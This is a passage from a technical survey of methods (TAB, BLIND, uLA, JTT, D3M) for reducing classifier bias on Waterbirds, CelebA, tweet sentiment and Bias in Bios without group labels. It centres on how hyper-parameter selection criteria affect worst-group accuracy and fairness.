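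The same calculation does not explain the gap on CelebA. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who had made no corrections to that dataset, reported 78.0%, while the 2024 paper reported 37.0%. The standard models in the two papers differ by 12 points, and selection accounts for about three more at a price of unawareness of 1.07, which leaves about 26 points unexplained. None of the thresholds tried in 2024, including the published one, came close to the original result on the smaller training set.

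### TAB

If selection without labels favours biased models, one remedy is to have nothing to select. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB) on this principle. Like JTT, it trains twice and repeats examples that a first model found hard, but it avoids having to choose the epoch at which to look for them:

1. Train a first model with standard training and record the loss of every training example at every epoch. After $T$ epochs, example $i$ has a loss history $h^{(i)}=(\ell^{(i)}_1,\dots,\ell^{(i)}_T)$.
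2. Within each class, divide the loss histories into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors together. The larger cluster should hold mostly bias-aligned examples, whose loss falls early, and the smaller one should be rich in bias-conflicting examples.
3. Draw random examples from the smaller cluster and add copies of them until both clusters are the same size. A class with clusters of 900 and 100 examples gains 800 copies.
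4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Unlike JTT's error set, the loss history still shows which examples were hard early on, even after the first model has memorised them.

| Dataset | Standard training | TAB | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Odd | 56.0% | 81.9% | 57.7% |
| cMNIST | 47.0% | 63.3% | 59.3% |
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 40.0% | 85.7% |
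| BAR | 29.6% | 38.9% | not applicable |

TAB improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets and lowered overall accuracy by less than a point on Waterbirds and CelebA. On a bird dataset with 200 species and no known bias, it lowered overall accuracy by about two points. A single TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as standard training, but the complete hyper-parameter search for JTT took almost 15 times as long as TAB on cMNIST.

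The CelebA result is weak. TAB closed about a tenth of the gap between standard training and group DRO, compared with almost half on Waterbirds. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the five-point gain amounts to about nine photographs. Learning from Failure averaged 45.6% across its seven untuned candidates, which is better than TAB's result.

The makeup of the clusters may explain this difference. TAB placed 41% of the bias-conflicting examples in the smaller clusters on both datasets. But after upsampling, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a bias-conflicting share of 66% for Waterbirds and 9% for CelebA. These are probably shares of the upsampled clusters, since those clusters make up only half of the enlarged dataset. On CelebA, then, most of the copies were of bias-aligned faces that happened to be difficult for the first model.

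### Whether TAB escapes selection

TAB has a price of exactly 1 on every dataset because it has only one candidate model, so the best model and the selected model are the same. Standard training with a single fixed learning rate would also have a price of 1, so the evidence that TAB works is its worst-group accuracy, not its price.

TAB is also free of hyper-parameters only in a narrow sense. It reuses the learning rate and regularisation strength chosen for standard training on the basis of overall accuracy, and it uses validation accuracy to decide when to stop training its final model. These settings greatly affected standard training on Waterbirds. If Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had run TAB with all eight combinations, its price of unawareness might well have been above 1.

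Fixed design choices can carry information from group labels, as can settings copied from earlier papers. TAB fixes several choices, including using the whole loss history, forming two clusters per class and upsampling to equal size. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues motivated this design with plots for Waterbirds and CelebA that required the datasets' group labels. The plots showed how quickly a single epoch's mistakes stop identifying the bias-conflicting examples, and how concentrated those examples are in the smaller cluster. The two clusters per class also happen to match the two groups per class in both datasets.

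This influence is much weaker than that of tuning on worst-group accuracy, and TAB's results on other datasets suggest that it did not decide the outcome. TAB gained between 9 and 26 points on Even-Odd, cMNIST and BAR, which were not in the plots. It worked on cMNIST even though each digit there comes in ten colours, so two clusters do not match the groups. However, each of the five datasets has one strong correlation tied to the class, with a small minority of exceptions. TAB assumes this structure, and a developer cannot confirm it in a new dataset without some knowledge of the groups.

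### When overall accuracy is an adequate criterion

Overall accuracy is a reasonable criterion when the candidates do not trade accuracy on common examples for accuracy on rare ones. This holds for the standard training results, because a poor learning rate hurts every group. Overall accuracy is also adequate when bias-conflicting examples make up enough of the validation set that gains on them outweigh losses elsewhere. In the earlier two-model example, the threshold was about 9%. A developer without group labels usually cannot check either condition.

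Few recent studies test the criterion directly. Many comparisons, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), select every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods meant to work without group labels. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) did test it in *Stylized Meta-Album*, where they redrew photographs in different artistic styles and made each class correlate with one style. On a dataset of textures, they tuned the same method by overall accuracy, by worst-group accuracy and by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. With eight classes and eight styles (64 groups), tuning on overall accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning on worst-group accuracy itself. With four or more classes, tuning on the average of the three worst groups did better than tuning on worst-group accuracy.

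This result is of little help to a developer without group labels. Mussard and colleagues used group-balanced validation sets, so their overall accuracy already contained group information, and the method they tuned balances the groups in training. Their result shows a weakness of worst-group accuracy. When there are many small groups, it is often close to zero for every candidate and depends heavily on chance.

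Simulations by Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, point to the same weakness. They created an artificial problem in which different models minimize total loss and worst-group loss, then tuned several algorithms on each measure. Tuning on worst-group loss improved results for the worst group with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260, when one algorithm served that group worse than if it had been tuned on total loss. They recommend tuning on the target metric when validation data are plentiful, but note that total loss is often more reliable when validation data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise reports that group-based scores can select poor models when the validation set has very few minority examples.

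More labelled examples reduce the noise in worst-group accuracy, but selecting on overall accuracy with a skewed validation set is systematically biased towards models that rely on the shortcut. More data with the same skew makes choosing such a model more likely.

Worst-class accuracy, measured on the class where the model does worst, is a possible compromise because it needs only class labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* describes trying overall, worst-class and worst-group accuracy for model selection, and uses worst-class accuracy in comparisons without group labels. Its method retrains a network's last layer on half of the validation set and selects on the other half. It reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the balanced validation set supplied group information to both steps. The 84.4% on CelebA is better evidence because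 that validation set keeps its skew. But only 182 of its 3,056 blond faces are men, so selecting on worst-class accuracy can prevent poor accuracy on blond faces overall while showing little about accuracy on the men.

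## BLIND and choosing hyper-parameters without measuring fairness

Selecting the model with the highest overall accuracy tends to discard the settings at which debiasing works. In a study of language models, Orgad and Belinkov instead fixed how much accuracy they were willing to lose and looked for the strongest debiasing within that limit. The study first appeared in 2022 as *Debiasing NLP Models Without Demographic Information*. In a revised version published in July 2023, they named the method BLIND, for "bias removal with no demographics".

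"BLIND: Bias Removal With No Demographics" aims to be "label-free" in the broader sense, using no group labels in training or tuning. It points out that Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on the fairness metric they hoped to improve.

### The success detector and the reweighted loss

A language model used for classification turns a text into a vector, its internal representation, and a final layer turns that vector into a predicted class. BLIND adds a small classifier called the success detector, a single linear layer that takes the same vector and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. It receives no information about the classes themselves. Its training labels come from comparing the main model's predictions with the true classes, so they change as the main model learns and never involve group labels.

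Orgad and Belinkov reason that if such a simple detector can predict success without knowing the task, the representation must contain some simple feature that makes the text easy. They expect simple features in complex language tasks to be spurious. BLIND therefore gives less weight to texts on which the detector is right:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=-\big(1-p_s(x)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y(x)$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the main model's probability for the true class, and $p_s(x)$ is the detector's probability for the actual outcome, success or failure. The hyper-parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and $\gamma=0$ gives standard training. If two texts have detector probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, their weights at $\gamma=1$ are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of four to one. At $\gamma=4$ the ratio is 256 to one.

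The other hyper-parameter is a temperature, $t$, which divides the detector's scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities towards one half. A probability of 0.9 at $t=1$ becomes 0.75 at $t=2$ and 0.57 at $t=8$. At $\gamma=4$, this raises the text's weight from 0.0001 to about 0.004 and 0.035 respectively. Orgad and Belinkov added the temperature because training often collapsed at high values of $\gamma$.

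BLIND mostly reduces the weight of texts that the main model already classifies correctly. With DeBERTa, one of the two pretrained language models in the study, it penalised 95% of the correctly classified tweets and 13% of the misclassified ones. For biographies, the shares were 94% and 36%. This resembles JTT, which repeats the examples that a first model got wrong. The detector may also have learned little beyond the main model's general success rate. With BERT, the other language model, the detector's accuracy on tweets was 76%, the same as the main model's test accuracy. On the same data, a detector could reach 76% by always predicting that the main model is correct.

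The reweighting seems to affect the group information in BERT's representations, even though BLIND uses no group labels in training. Orgad and Belinkov trained separate classifiers to recover gender or dialect from these representations, and recovery generally became harder as $\gamma$ increased, with some noise.

### An accuracy floor in place of a fairness score

*FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of debiasing methods, includes BLIND and leaves $\gamma$ and the temperature $t$ for the user to set. Orgad and Belinkov tried every combination of five values of $\gamma$ (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and four of $t$ (1, 2, 4 and 8). They plotted accuracy and several fairness metrics as heat maps and saw that accuracy and measured bias both tended to fall as $\gamma$ rose. They concluded that a loss of accuracy could serve as a proxy for a reduction in bias.

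Their rule sets a floor at 95% of the best accuracy on the task with the same language model. If the best combination reaches 80%, any combination above 76% is acceptable. In the 2022 version, the developer picks the acceptable combination with the lowest accuracy. An appendix to the 2023 version instead recommends the highest $\gamma$ and the lowest $t$ that stay above the floor.

These two rules can select different models. The later rule is also ambiguous when the highest acceptable $\gamma$ works only at a high temperature. For example, it does not rank $\gamma=16$ with $t=8$ against $\gamma=8$ with $t=1$. The evidence for preferring a low temperature is weak, since the 2022 version reports no clear pattern in how $t$ affects bias.

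Both versions also describe a criterion called distance to optimum, which Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) introduced in *Balancing out Bias*. It places each model on a plot of accuracy against bias and measures how far the model lies from an ideal point. Orgad and Belinkov put the ideal point at the highest accuracy in their experiments and zero bias:

$$\text{DTO}(f)=\sqrt{\big(\text{Acc}_{\max}-\text{Acc}(f)\big)^2+\text{Bias}(f)^2}$$

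where $\text{Bias}(f)$ is the average of their fairness metrics. A smaller distance is better. Han and colleagues' own results on Bias in Bios, for which they used a normalised distance, show how the criterion settles a compromise. Standard training had 82.3% accuracy and a gap of 16.0 points between women and men. One way of balancing the training data gave 74.7% and 7.4 points, and another gave 79.4% and 9.7 points. The distances were 0.093, 0.092 and 0.043, so the third model won although it was neither the most accurate nor the fairest.

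Distance to optimum requires group labels because one of its two coordinates is a fairness metric. The accuracy floor requires only the true classes. BLIND's published results therefore support label-free tuning only if Orgad and Belinkov used the accuracy floor to select the models.

### Results on tweets and biographies

In the sentiment task, the model must classify tweets as happy or sad. The dataset has 100,000 tweets, labelled according to the emojis they originally contained. The group label is dialect, African American English or Standard American English, which is a rough proxy for race. An earlier study had predicted the dialect from the tweeters' locations. In the training data, 70% of happy tweets are in African American English and 70% of sad tweets are in Standard American English. The second task is Bias in Bios, whose training data keeps its original proportions of women and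 men.

Orgad and Belinkov summarise the true-positive-rate gap by taking its root mean square over the classes, so a value of 0.267 corresponds to a typical gap of about 27 percentage points. For occupations, they also report the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data. A high correlation means that the model does better on women in occupations where women are common and worse where they are rare.

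These are the results for BERT in the 2023 version, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy on tweets | Gap on tweets | Accuracy on occupations | Gap on occupations | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 83% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| JTT, with group labels in tuning | 76.7% | 0.194 | 85% | 0.14 | 0.76 |
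| Detector trained on group labels | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83% | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The method in the last row uses the same reweighted loss, but its detector predicts the group instead of whether the main model succeeds. Training with group labels reduced the gap on tweets by 0.143, about five times as much as BLIND did, at almost the same accuracy. JTT also did better than BLIND on tweets.

On occupation prediction, BLIND left the average gap unchanged but weakened its correlation with the share of women in each occupation. It also improved sufficiency from 1.56 to 1.10. Sufficiency measures whether a predicted occupation is equally trustworthy for women and men, and lower scores are better. JTT reached only 1.42. BLIND did better than JTT on both measures but lost about two more points of accuracy. Deleting names and gendered words from the biographies gave a sufficiency score of 0.90 and a correlation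 of 0.70 without lowering accuracy. This requires no group labels for individual people, but the developer has to know that gender is the problem.

### Which criterion selected the published models

The 2022 version reports the accuracy-floor result and adds a row for tuning with a group-labelled validation set wherever this gave a different result. The accuracy floor did as well as labelled tuning in three of the four cases: BERT on both tasks and DeBERTa on occupations.

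The exception was DeBERTa on tweets. In this table, independence measures how much the model's predictions differ between the dialects. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

| DeBERTa on tweets | Accuracy | Gap | Independence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.775 | 0.270 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 2022 version, accuracy floor | 0.765 | 0.279 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| 2022 version, group-labelled tuning | 0.782 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
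| 2023 version, BLIND | 0.782 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

Here, selecting with the accuracy floor gave a model with a slightly larger gap than standard training did. The model chosen with group labels was both fairer and more accurate, which contradicts the idea that lower accuracy signals reduced bias. Orgad and Belinkov acknowledged in 2022 that debiasing was sometimes impossible without an annotated validation set.

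The 2023 figures for BLIND match the 2022 figures for group-labelled tuning in every column. The revised paper most likely reports the model selected using group labels. The reworded rule, which chooses the highest $\gamma$ and lowest $t$, could have picked the same combination by coincidence. The 2022 rule could not have picked it from the same runs, because another acceptable model had lower accuracy. This result is therefore poor evidence that BLIND can be tuned without labels.

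The other results are less troubling. The occupation results for BERT agree between the versions, and labelled tuning made no difference to them in 2022, so they do not depend on the criterion. For BERT on tweets, the gap changed from 0.221 at 74.2% accuracy in 2022 to 0.240 at 76.1% in 2023. As expected under the original rule, the 2022 accuracy is just above 74.0%, which is 95% of the standard model's test accuracy. The 2023 result must come from a different hyper-parameter combination or from new training runs, and how Orgad and Belinkov chose it cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

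### The control with random detector labels

Reweighting might reduce bias just by disturbing the training. To check this, Orgad and Belinkov trained a control model whose detector learned from random labels, so its weights should carry no information about which texts are easy. If BLIND works as intended, it should do clearly better than this control.

| Tweets, 2023 version | Gap, BERT | Independence, BERT | Gap, DeBERTa | Independence, DeBERTa |
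|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.047 |
| Control | 0.253 | 0.038 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| BLIND | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.243 | 0.028 |

With BERT, the control reduced the gap about half as much as BLIND did. The 0.013 difference between them is smaller than BLIND's standard deviation of 0.020 across runs. With DeBERTa, the control and BLIND had the same gap. BLIND did better on independence with both language models, but the control had the smaller gap in precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct.

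The main table of the 2022 version lists the BERT control's gap as 0.480 rather than 0.253, which is probably an error. Orgad and Belinkov also calculate the plain sum of the gaps over the two classes, which was 0.472 for standard training, and 0.480 would fit that measure. They describe the control as statistically indistinguishable from standard training, which would be surprising if its gap were nearly twice as large. With 0.480, BLIND would appear to have halved the control's gap, but with 0.253, the gaps for BLIND and the control are almost equal.

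The comparison with the control favours BLIND more on occupations. With BERT, the control's correlation with the share of women was 0.80 and its sufficiency score was 1.60. Standard training gave similar results, at 0.81 and 1.56, while BLIND's were much lower, at 0.69 and 1.10. However, BLIND's sufficiency score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

### Group information in the validation data and in the rule

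Orgad and Belinkov used group-balanced validation and test sets for both tasks. The balanced test sets make the measurements of bias more reliable. But because the validation sets were also balanced, group labels influenced both the accuracy floor and the stopping point, which was the epoch with the highest validation accuracy out of ten.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how much the balance helped on tweets. Suppose that in each class the model does better on the dialect that was more common there in training. If the validation set had the same 70/30 skew as the training set, the better-served dialect would make up 70% of each class instead of 50%, so accuracy would rise by 0.2 times the average gap:

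$$\text{Acc}_{70/30}=\text{Acc}_{50/50}+0.2\times\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Gap}_{\text{happy}}+\text{Gap}_{\text{sad}}\big)$$

| BERT on tweets | Accuracy, balanced data | Share of standard accuracy | Estimated accuracy, skewed data | Share of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.9% | 100% | 82.6% | 100% |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 97.7% | 80.1% | 97.0% |
| Detector trained on group labels | 76.2% | 97.8% | 78.6% | 95.1% |

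The fairest model easily meets a 95% accuracy floor on balanced data but only just meets it on skewed data. If the skew were 95/5, as in Waterbirds, and the gaps stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 92% of the standard model's, too low to meet the floor. Using an accuracy floor is less sensitive to skew than choosing the most accurate model, because the floor allows some loss. But skew makes the accuracy lost to fairness look larger, and a developer without group labels cannot tell by how much.

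Group labels also influenced the rule, because it is based on heat maps of fairness metrics. These heat maps come from the same tasks and language models on which the study then evaluates the rule. The rule's agreement with labelled tuning in three of four cases is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement would be on data not used to design the rule.

A developer can still apply the rule to new data without group labels. It requires only a validation set with the true classes and a decision about how much accuracy to give up. But the selected model may not be fairer. The rule is based on the assumption that giving up accuracy improves fairness, so it would also accept a setting that merely damages the model, and a developer cannot distinguish the two cases from overall accuracy. This is one reason Orgad and Belinkov themselves advise collecting a small labelled set to check the result.

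### Accuracy floors in later studies

The floor is itself a hyper-parameter, and later researchers have set it differently. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) used 97% in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. Their method, DAFair, starts from pairs of sentences such as "This is a biography about a male" and the female equivalent. It trains the language model to make each text's representation equally similar to both. The developer doesn't need group labels for individual texts but has to name the groups in advance.

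For every method, Iskander and colleagues chose the most extreme setting that kept accuracy above 97% of the standard model's. Their comparison of JTT, BLIND and DAFair therefore uses no group labels for tuning. The figures below are for BERT, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy on occupations | Gap on occupations | Accuracy on tweets | Gap on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
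| Standard training | 83.4% | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 79.2% | 0.253 ± 0.008 |
| JTT | 81.3% | 0.142 ± 0.011 | 78.1% | 0.237 ± 0.019 |
| BLIND | 82.5% | 0.138 ± 0.012 | 76.5% | 0.227 ± 0.024 |
| DAFair | 82.3% | 0.123 ± 0.003 | 77.2% | 0.217 ± 0.008 |

All three methods reduced the average gap, and they did so again with a newer version of DeBERTa. This is encouraging for the accuracy floor, especially since JTT collapsed when Liu and colleagues selected it by overall accuracy. But the improvements for JTT and BLIND are small compared with the variation between runs. JTT lowered the gap on tweets by 0.017 here, compared with 0.073 in Orgad and Belinkov's study, which used group labels to tune it. The labels may explain this difference, but Iskander and colleagues also trained for one epoch instead of ten and searched other settings. Their study also reuses the two tasks on which Orgad and Belinkov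 developed the rule.

Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) set the floor at 98% in *MABR*. They attach a success detector to every layer of the language model and train the model to hide which texts the detectors have flagged. They say they keep the latest epoch above the floor, without group-labelled validation data, but they also cite distance to optimum as their way of balancing accuracy and fairness. These descriptions conflict, as they do in the BLIND study. On tweets with BERT, their method reduced the gap from 0.243 to 0.137, a much larger improvement than BLIND's, and lowered accuracy by half a point.

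However, their comparison adds little independent evidence about BLIND. For the occupation task with BERT, Yin and colleagues list sufficiency scores of 1.559 for standard training and 1.097 for BLIND. Both scores match Orgad and Belinkov's 2022 figures to three decimal places, as do the scores for two methods that use group labels.

*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested BLIND on different data, in a comparison of 13 debiasing methods for recognising emotions in speech. Lin and colleagues gave the training data a gender ratio of 20 to one within each emotion. They adapted BLIND's detector to predict what share of a recording's emotion labels the main model would get right. With one pretrained speech model, BLIND changed the true-positive-rate gap from 0.19 to 0.20 on podcast recordings and from 0.28 to 0.24 on acted speech. Lin and colleagues judged its performance almost identical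 to that of standard training. Reweighting the examples with gender labels reduced the same gaps to 0.08 and 0.17.

Lin and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 0.7, which is weaker than any value in Orgad and Belinkov's search. A developer who used the accuracy floor to choose $\gamma$ would have tried stronger settings. The poor result therefore shows that BLIND can have little effect at a default strength, but it does not test the selection rule on new data.

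## Validating on inferred groups instead of labelled ones

A developer without group labels can guess which group each validation example belongs to and use those guesses to compute a fairness metric. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which uses the same inferred groups to train the model and to choose its hyper-parameters.

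### How uLA infers groups

The method has five steps:

1. Pretrain a network on the training images without any labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues used MoCoV2+, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of one image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones.
2. Freeze the network and fit a single linear layer on top of it to predict the class. This is the biased classifier.
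3. Run the biased classifier on the training set and estimate how often each true class occurs with each biased prediction.
4. Start a second model from the pretrained network and train it to predict the class, with a correction based on those frequencies.
5. After every epoch, divide the validation set by true class and biased prediction, score the second model on each part, and keep the version with the best score.

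A linear layer on frozen features has little capacity to memorise exceptions. If a shortcut separates most of the classes, the layer will rely on it, and its mistakes will fall mainly on bias-conflicting examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested a linear classifier on pretrained features using coloured digits, where 1% of the training images broke the correlation between digit and colour. It recognised 98.9% of digits when the colours followed the training pattern and 27.0% when they were random. On CelebA the corresponding figures were 94.0% and 75.4%, so the classifier had also learned a good deal about hair colour itself, and its predictions are a less exact stand-in for gender.

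The correction in step 4 is called logit adjustment. During training, the second model's probability for class $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p\big(y\mid b(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the model's own score for the class, $b(x)$ is the biased prediction, and $\hat p(y\mid b)$ is the estimated share of training examples with that prediction that belong to class $y$. The hyper-parameter $\eta$ sets the strength, and $\eta=0$ gives standard training.

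Suppose that 95% of the images the biased classifier labels as waterbirds are waterbirds. With $\eta=1$ and a second model that has learned nothing yet, a waterbird among these images has a loss of $-\ln 0.95$, about 0.05, and a landbird has a loss of $-\ln 0.05$, about 3. Learning the shortcut again would barely reduce the loss, so training concentrates on features that identify the exceptions. After training, the model predicts from $h_\theta$ alone, without the correction.

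### Scoring a model on the inferred groups

With $K$ classes, the true class and the biased prediction divide the validation set into $K^2$ cells. The validation score is the average of the accuracies in those cells:

$$\widehat{\text{BalAcc}}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\ \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,b}}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $S_{y,b}$ contains the validation examples of class $y$ for which the biased classifier predicts $b$. The following invented example has 1,000 validation images and two candidates, one that relies on the background and one that mostly does not.

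| True class | Biased prediction | Images | Shortcut model correct | Debiased model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Landbird | 700 | 693 (99%) | 658 (94%) |
| Landbird | Waterbird | 30 | 12 (40%) | 24 (80%) |
| Waterbird | Landbird | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Waterbird | Waterbird | 250 | 245 (98%) | 235 (94%) |

The shortcut model has higher overall accuracy than the debiased model, 95.6% against 93.1%. But its average accuracy across the four cells is only 66.8%, against 84.5% for the debiased model, so uLA's score selects the debiased model.

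A developer can also use the lowest cell accuracy (30% and 70% in this example) to imitate worst-group accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues used this minimum for Waterbirds and CelebA and the average for their other datasets. They found the minimum more suitable for tasks with few classes. With ten classes there are 100 cells, and the minimum would depend on whichever cell happened to contain a few difficult images.

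### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Tsirigotis and colleagues compare it with logit correction (LC), a related method that trains its biased and final networks together. LC reached 90.5% and 88.1%, but its developers tuned it with group labels. The 1.6-point difference on CelebA is smaller than uLA's standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. Since the two methods also train differently, neither gap isolates the cost of tuning without labels.

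For uLA, the researchers tried 128 random configurations on Waterbirds and 64 on CelebA, and for each dataset kept the one that scored best on the inferred groups. Both chosen configurations used the largest $\eta$ in the search, 3 on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. In contrast, selecting by overall accuracy had led to the weakest available setting for Learning from Failure. The selected Waterbirds model had 91.5% overall accuracy, about six points below standard training, so a developer selecting for overall accuracy would have discarded it. However, the search range for $\eta$ started at 1, so no criterion could have turned the debiasing off completely.

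The CelebA results are better evidence for the whole procedure than the Waterbirds results. On Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues skipped the label-free pretraining and, like earlier studies, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They also kept the balanced validation set that comes with Waterbirds, which gives the inferred groups far more exceptions than skewed data would.

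Tsirigotis and colleagues also used group labels to check that self-supervised pretraining had not erased the shortcut from the representations. This can happen when the image alterations remove the shortcut, for example by changing colours. To check, they trained a linear classifier to predict the group label from the representations. The check did not select the final model, but a developer without group labels could not run it.

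### When the criterion collapses

The most direct test of the criterion used a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class usually has its own type of image corruption, and 1% of the training images break the pattern. Tsirigotis and colleagues ran a hyper-parameter search and found a correlation of 0.82 between each configuration's score on the inferred groups and its true group-balanced test accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.69 when the biased classifier was a network trained on the class labels in the ordinary way.

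Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for 67% of the variation in test accuracy in one case and 48% in the other. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations, 0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77, overlap slightly, and the comparison covers only one dataset. The comparison supports self-supervised pretraining but does not establish how large the advantage is.

Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to memorisation. An ordinary network can fit the whole training set, and a biased classifier that makes no mistakes identifies no exceptions to the shortcut. In the example above, the 30 misclassified landbirds would be grouped with the other 700, and the 20 misclassified waterbirds with the other 250. The shortcut model would then score 96.6% on landbirds and 93.0% on waterbirds, against 93.4% and 92.2% for the debiased model, so the shortcut model would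 rank first again. When classes are of equal size, as in CIFAR-10, the average of the class accuracies is exactly the overall accuracy.

A complete collapse happens only if the biased classifier is also right on the validation images. A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data usually still fails on new ones, as Sagawa and colleagues' models did on Waterbirds. This may be why the correlation weakened but did not disappear. Memorisation does more direct harm in training, because the biased predictions there match the true classes, leaving the correction no exceptions to act on.

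### Worst-class accuracy

If the biased classifier makes no mistakes, the minimum over uLA's cells becomes worst-class accuracy, which a developer can compute without a biased classifier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested worst-class accuracy as a selection criterion in a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. They first examined the choice of stopping point by comparing, for each training run, the version that a criterion selected with the version that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the average drop in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

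| Dataset | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Loss with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CXRMultisite | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 2.4 | 10.2 |

In CheXpert, a model must classify chest X-rays as healthy or not, and groups are defined by race and gender. Healthy patients are a small minority, so a model can reach high overall accuracy while misclassifying most of them. Worst-class accuracy exposes this failure directly. This metric helps much less on CXRMultisite, where the class correlates with the hospital that took the X-ray.

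These figures assume that the other hyper-parameters are already fixed. Yang and colleagues also ran complete searches, with 16 random configurations per method, and selected by worst-group accuracy when validation labels were available and by worst-class accuracy when they were not. They report an average drop of less than two percent. That average hides large losses on some datasets, as these worst-group accuracies show:

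| Method | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned by worst class | CivilComments, tuned with group labels | CivilComments, tuned by worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Class reweighting | 81.5% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| JTT | 66.0% | 48.3% | 64.3% | 51.0% |

Class reweighting gives more weight to examples from smaller classes. Neither it nor JTT used group labels in training here, so the drops come from selection. Across the 17 methods that Yang and colleagues compared in both settings, the average drop on CelebA was nearly six points. JTT tuned by worst-class accuracy did worse than standard training on both datasets in the table. Tuning by worst-class accuracy caused almost no drop on Waterbirds, but the balanced validation set helps there again.

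Worst-class accuracy works best when the rare class causes most of the worst group's errors. It is less informative about a small group within a class, such as the blond men in CelebA. It is still a much better default than overall accuracy and takes no extra computation.

### Groups from the mistakes of several biased models

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, describe a method from 2021 that stays closer to JTT. It treats the examples that a first model misclassifies as a minority group, then trains a second model with more weight on that group or with group DRO. JTT needed group labels to tune both stages, and Bardenhagen and colleagues replaced them in three steps:

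1. Stop the first model after one epoch, which acts as very strong regularisation.
2. Choose its other settings by overall validation accuracy.
3. Train several such biased models and use each one's mistakes to divide the validation set. Choose the second model's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on these divisions, averaged over the biased models:

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{WGA}\big(f,\ \bar V_m\big)$$

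Here $M$ is the number of biased models and $\bar V_m$ is the validation set with groups inferred from the mistakes of model $m$. Selecting on overall accuracy favours biased models, which helps in step 2 because the first model needs to rely on the shortcut. Averaging gives more influence to examples that several biased models misclassify and less to those that only one got wrong by chance. Bardenhagen and colleagues report that averaging made the choice of stopping time more reliable.

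The workshop paper *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations* states in its abstract that its method recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use true group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA. JTT tuned with group labels reached 86.7% and 81.1%, so the claim is roughly right for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. uLA outperforms the workshop method by about 7.6 points on both datasets, although its pretraining and logit adjustment may account for much of that gain.

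### Automatic group discovery since 2024

Later methods infer groups from signals other than a first model's mistakes. TAB, for example, clusters loss histories, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the clusters only to build a training set, not to score models.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, infer groups from the training examples that each prediction depends on. For every validation example, they estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. Within each class, they find the direction in which these estimates vary most (the top principal component) and split the validation examples into groups along it. Their method, Auto-D3M, then removes the training examples that most harm the model's performance on the groups it handles poorly, and retrains the model.

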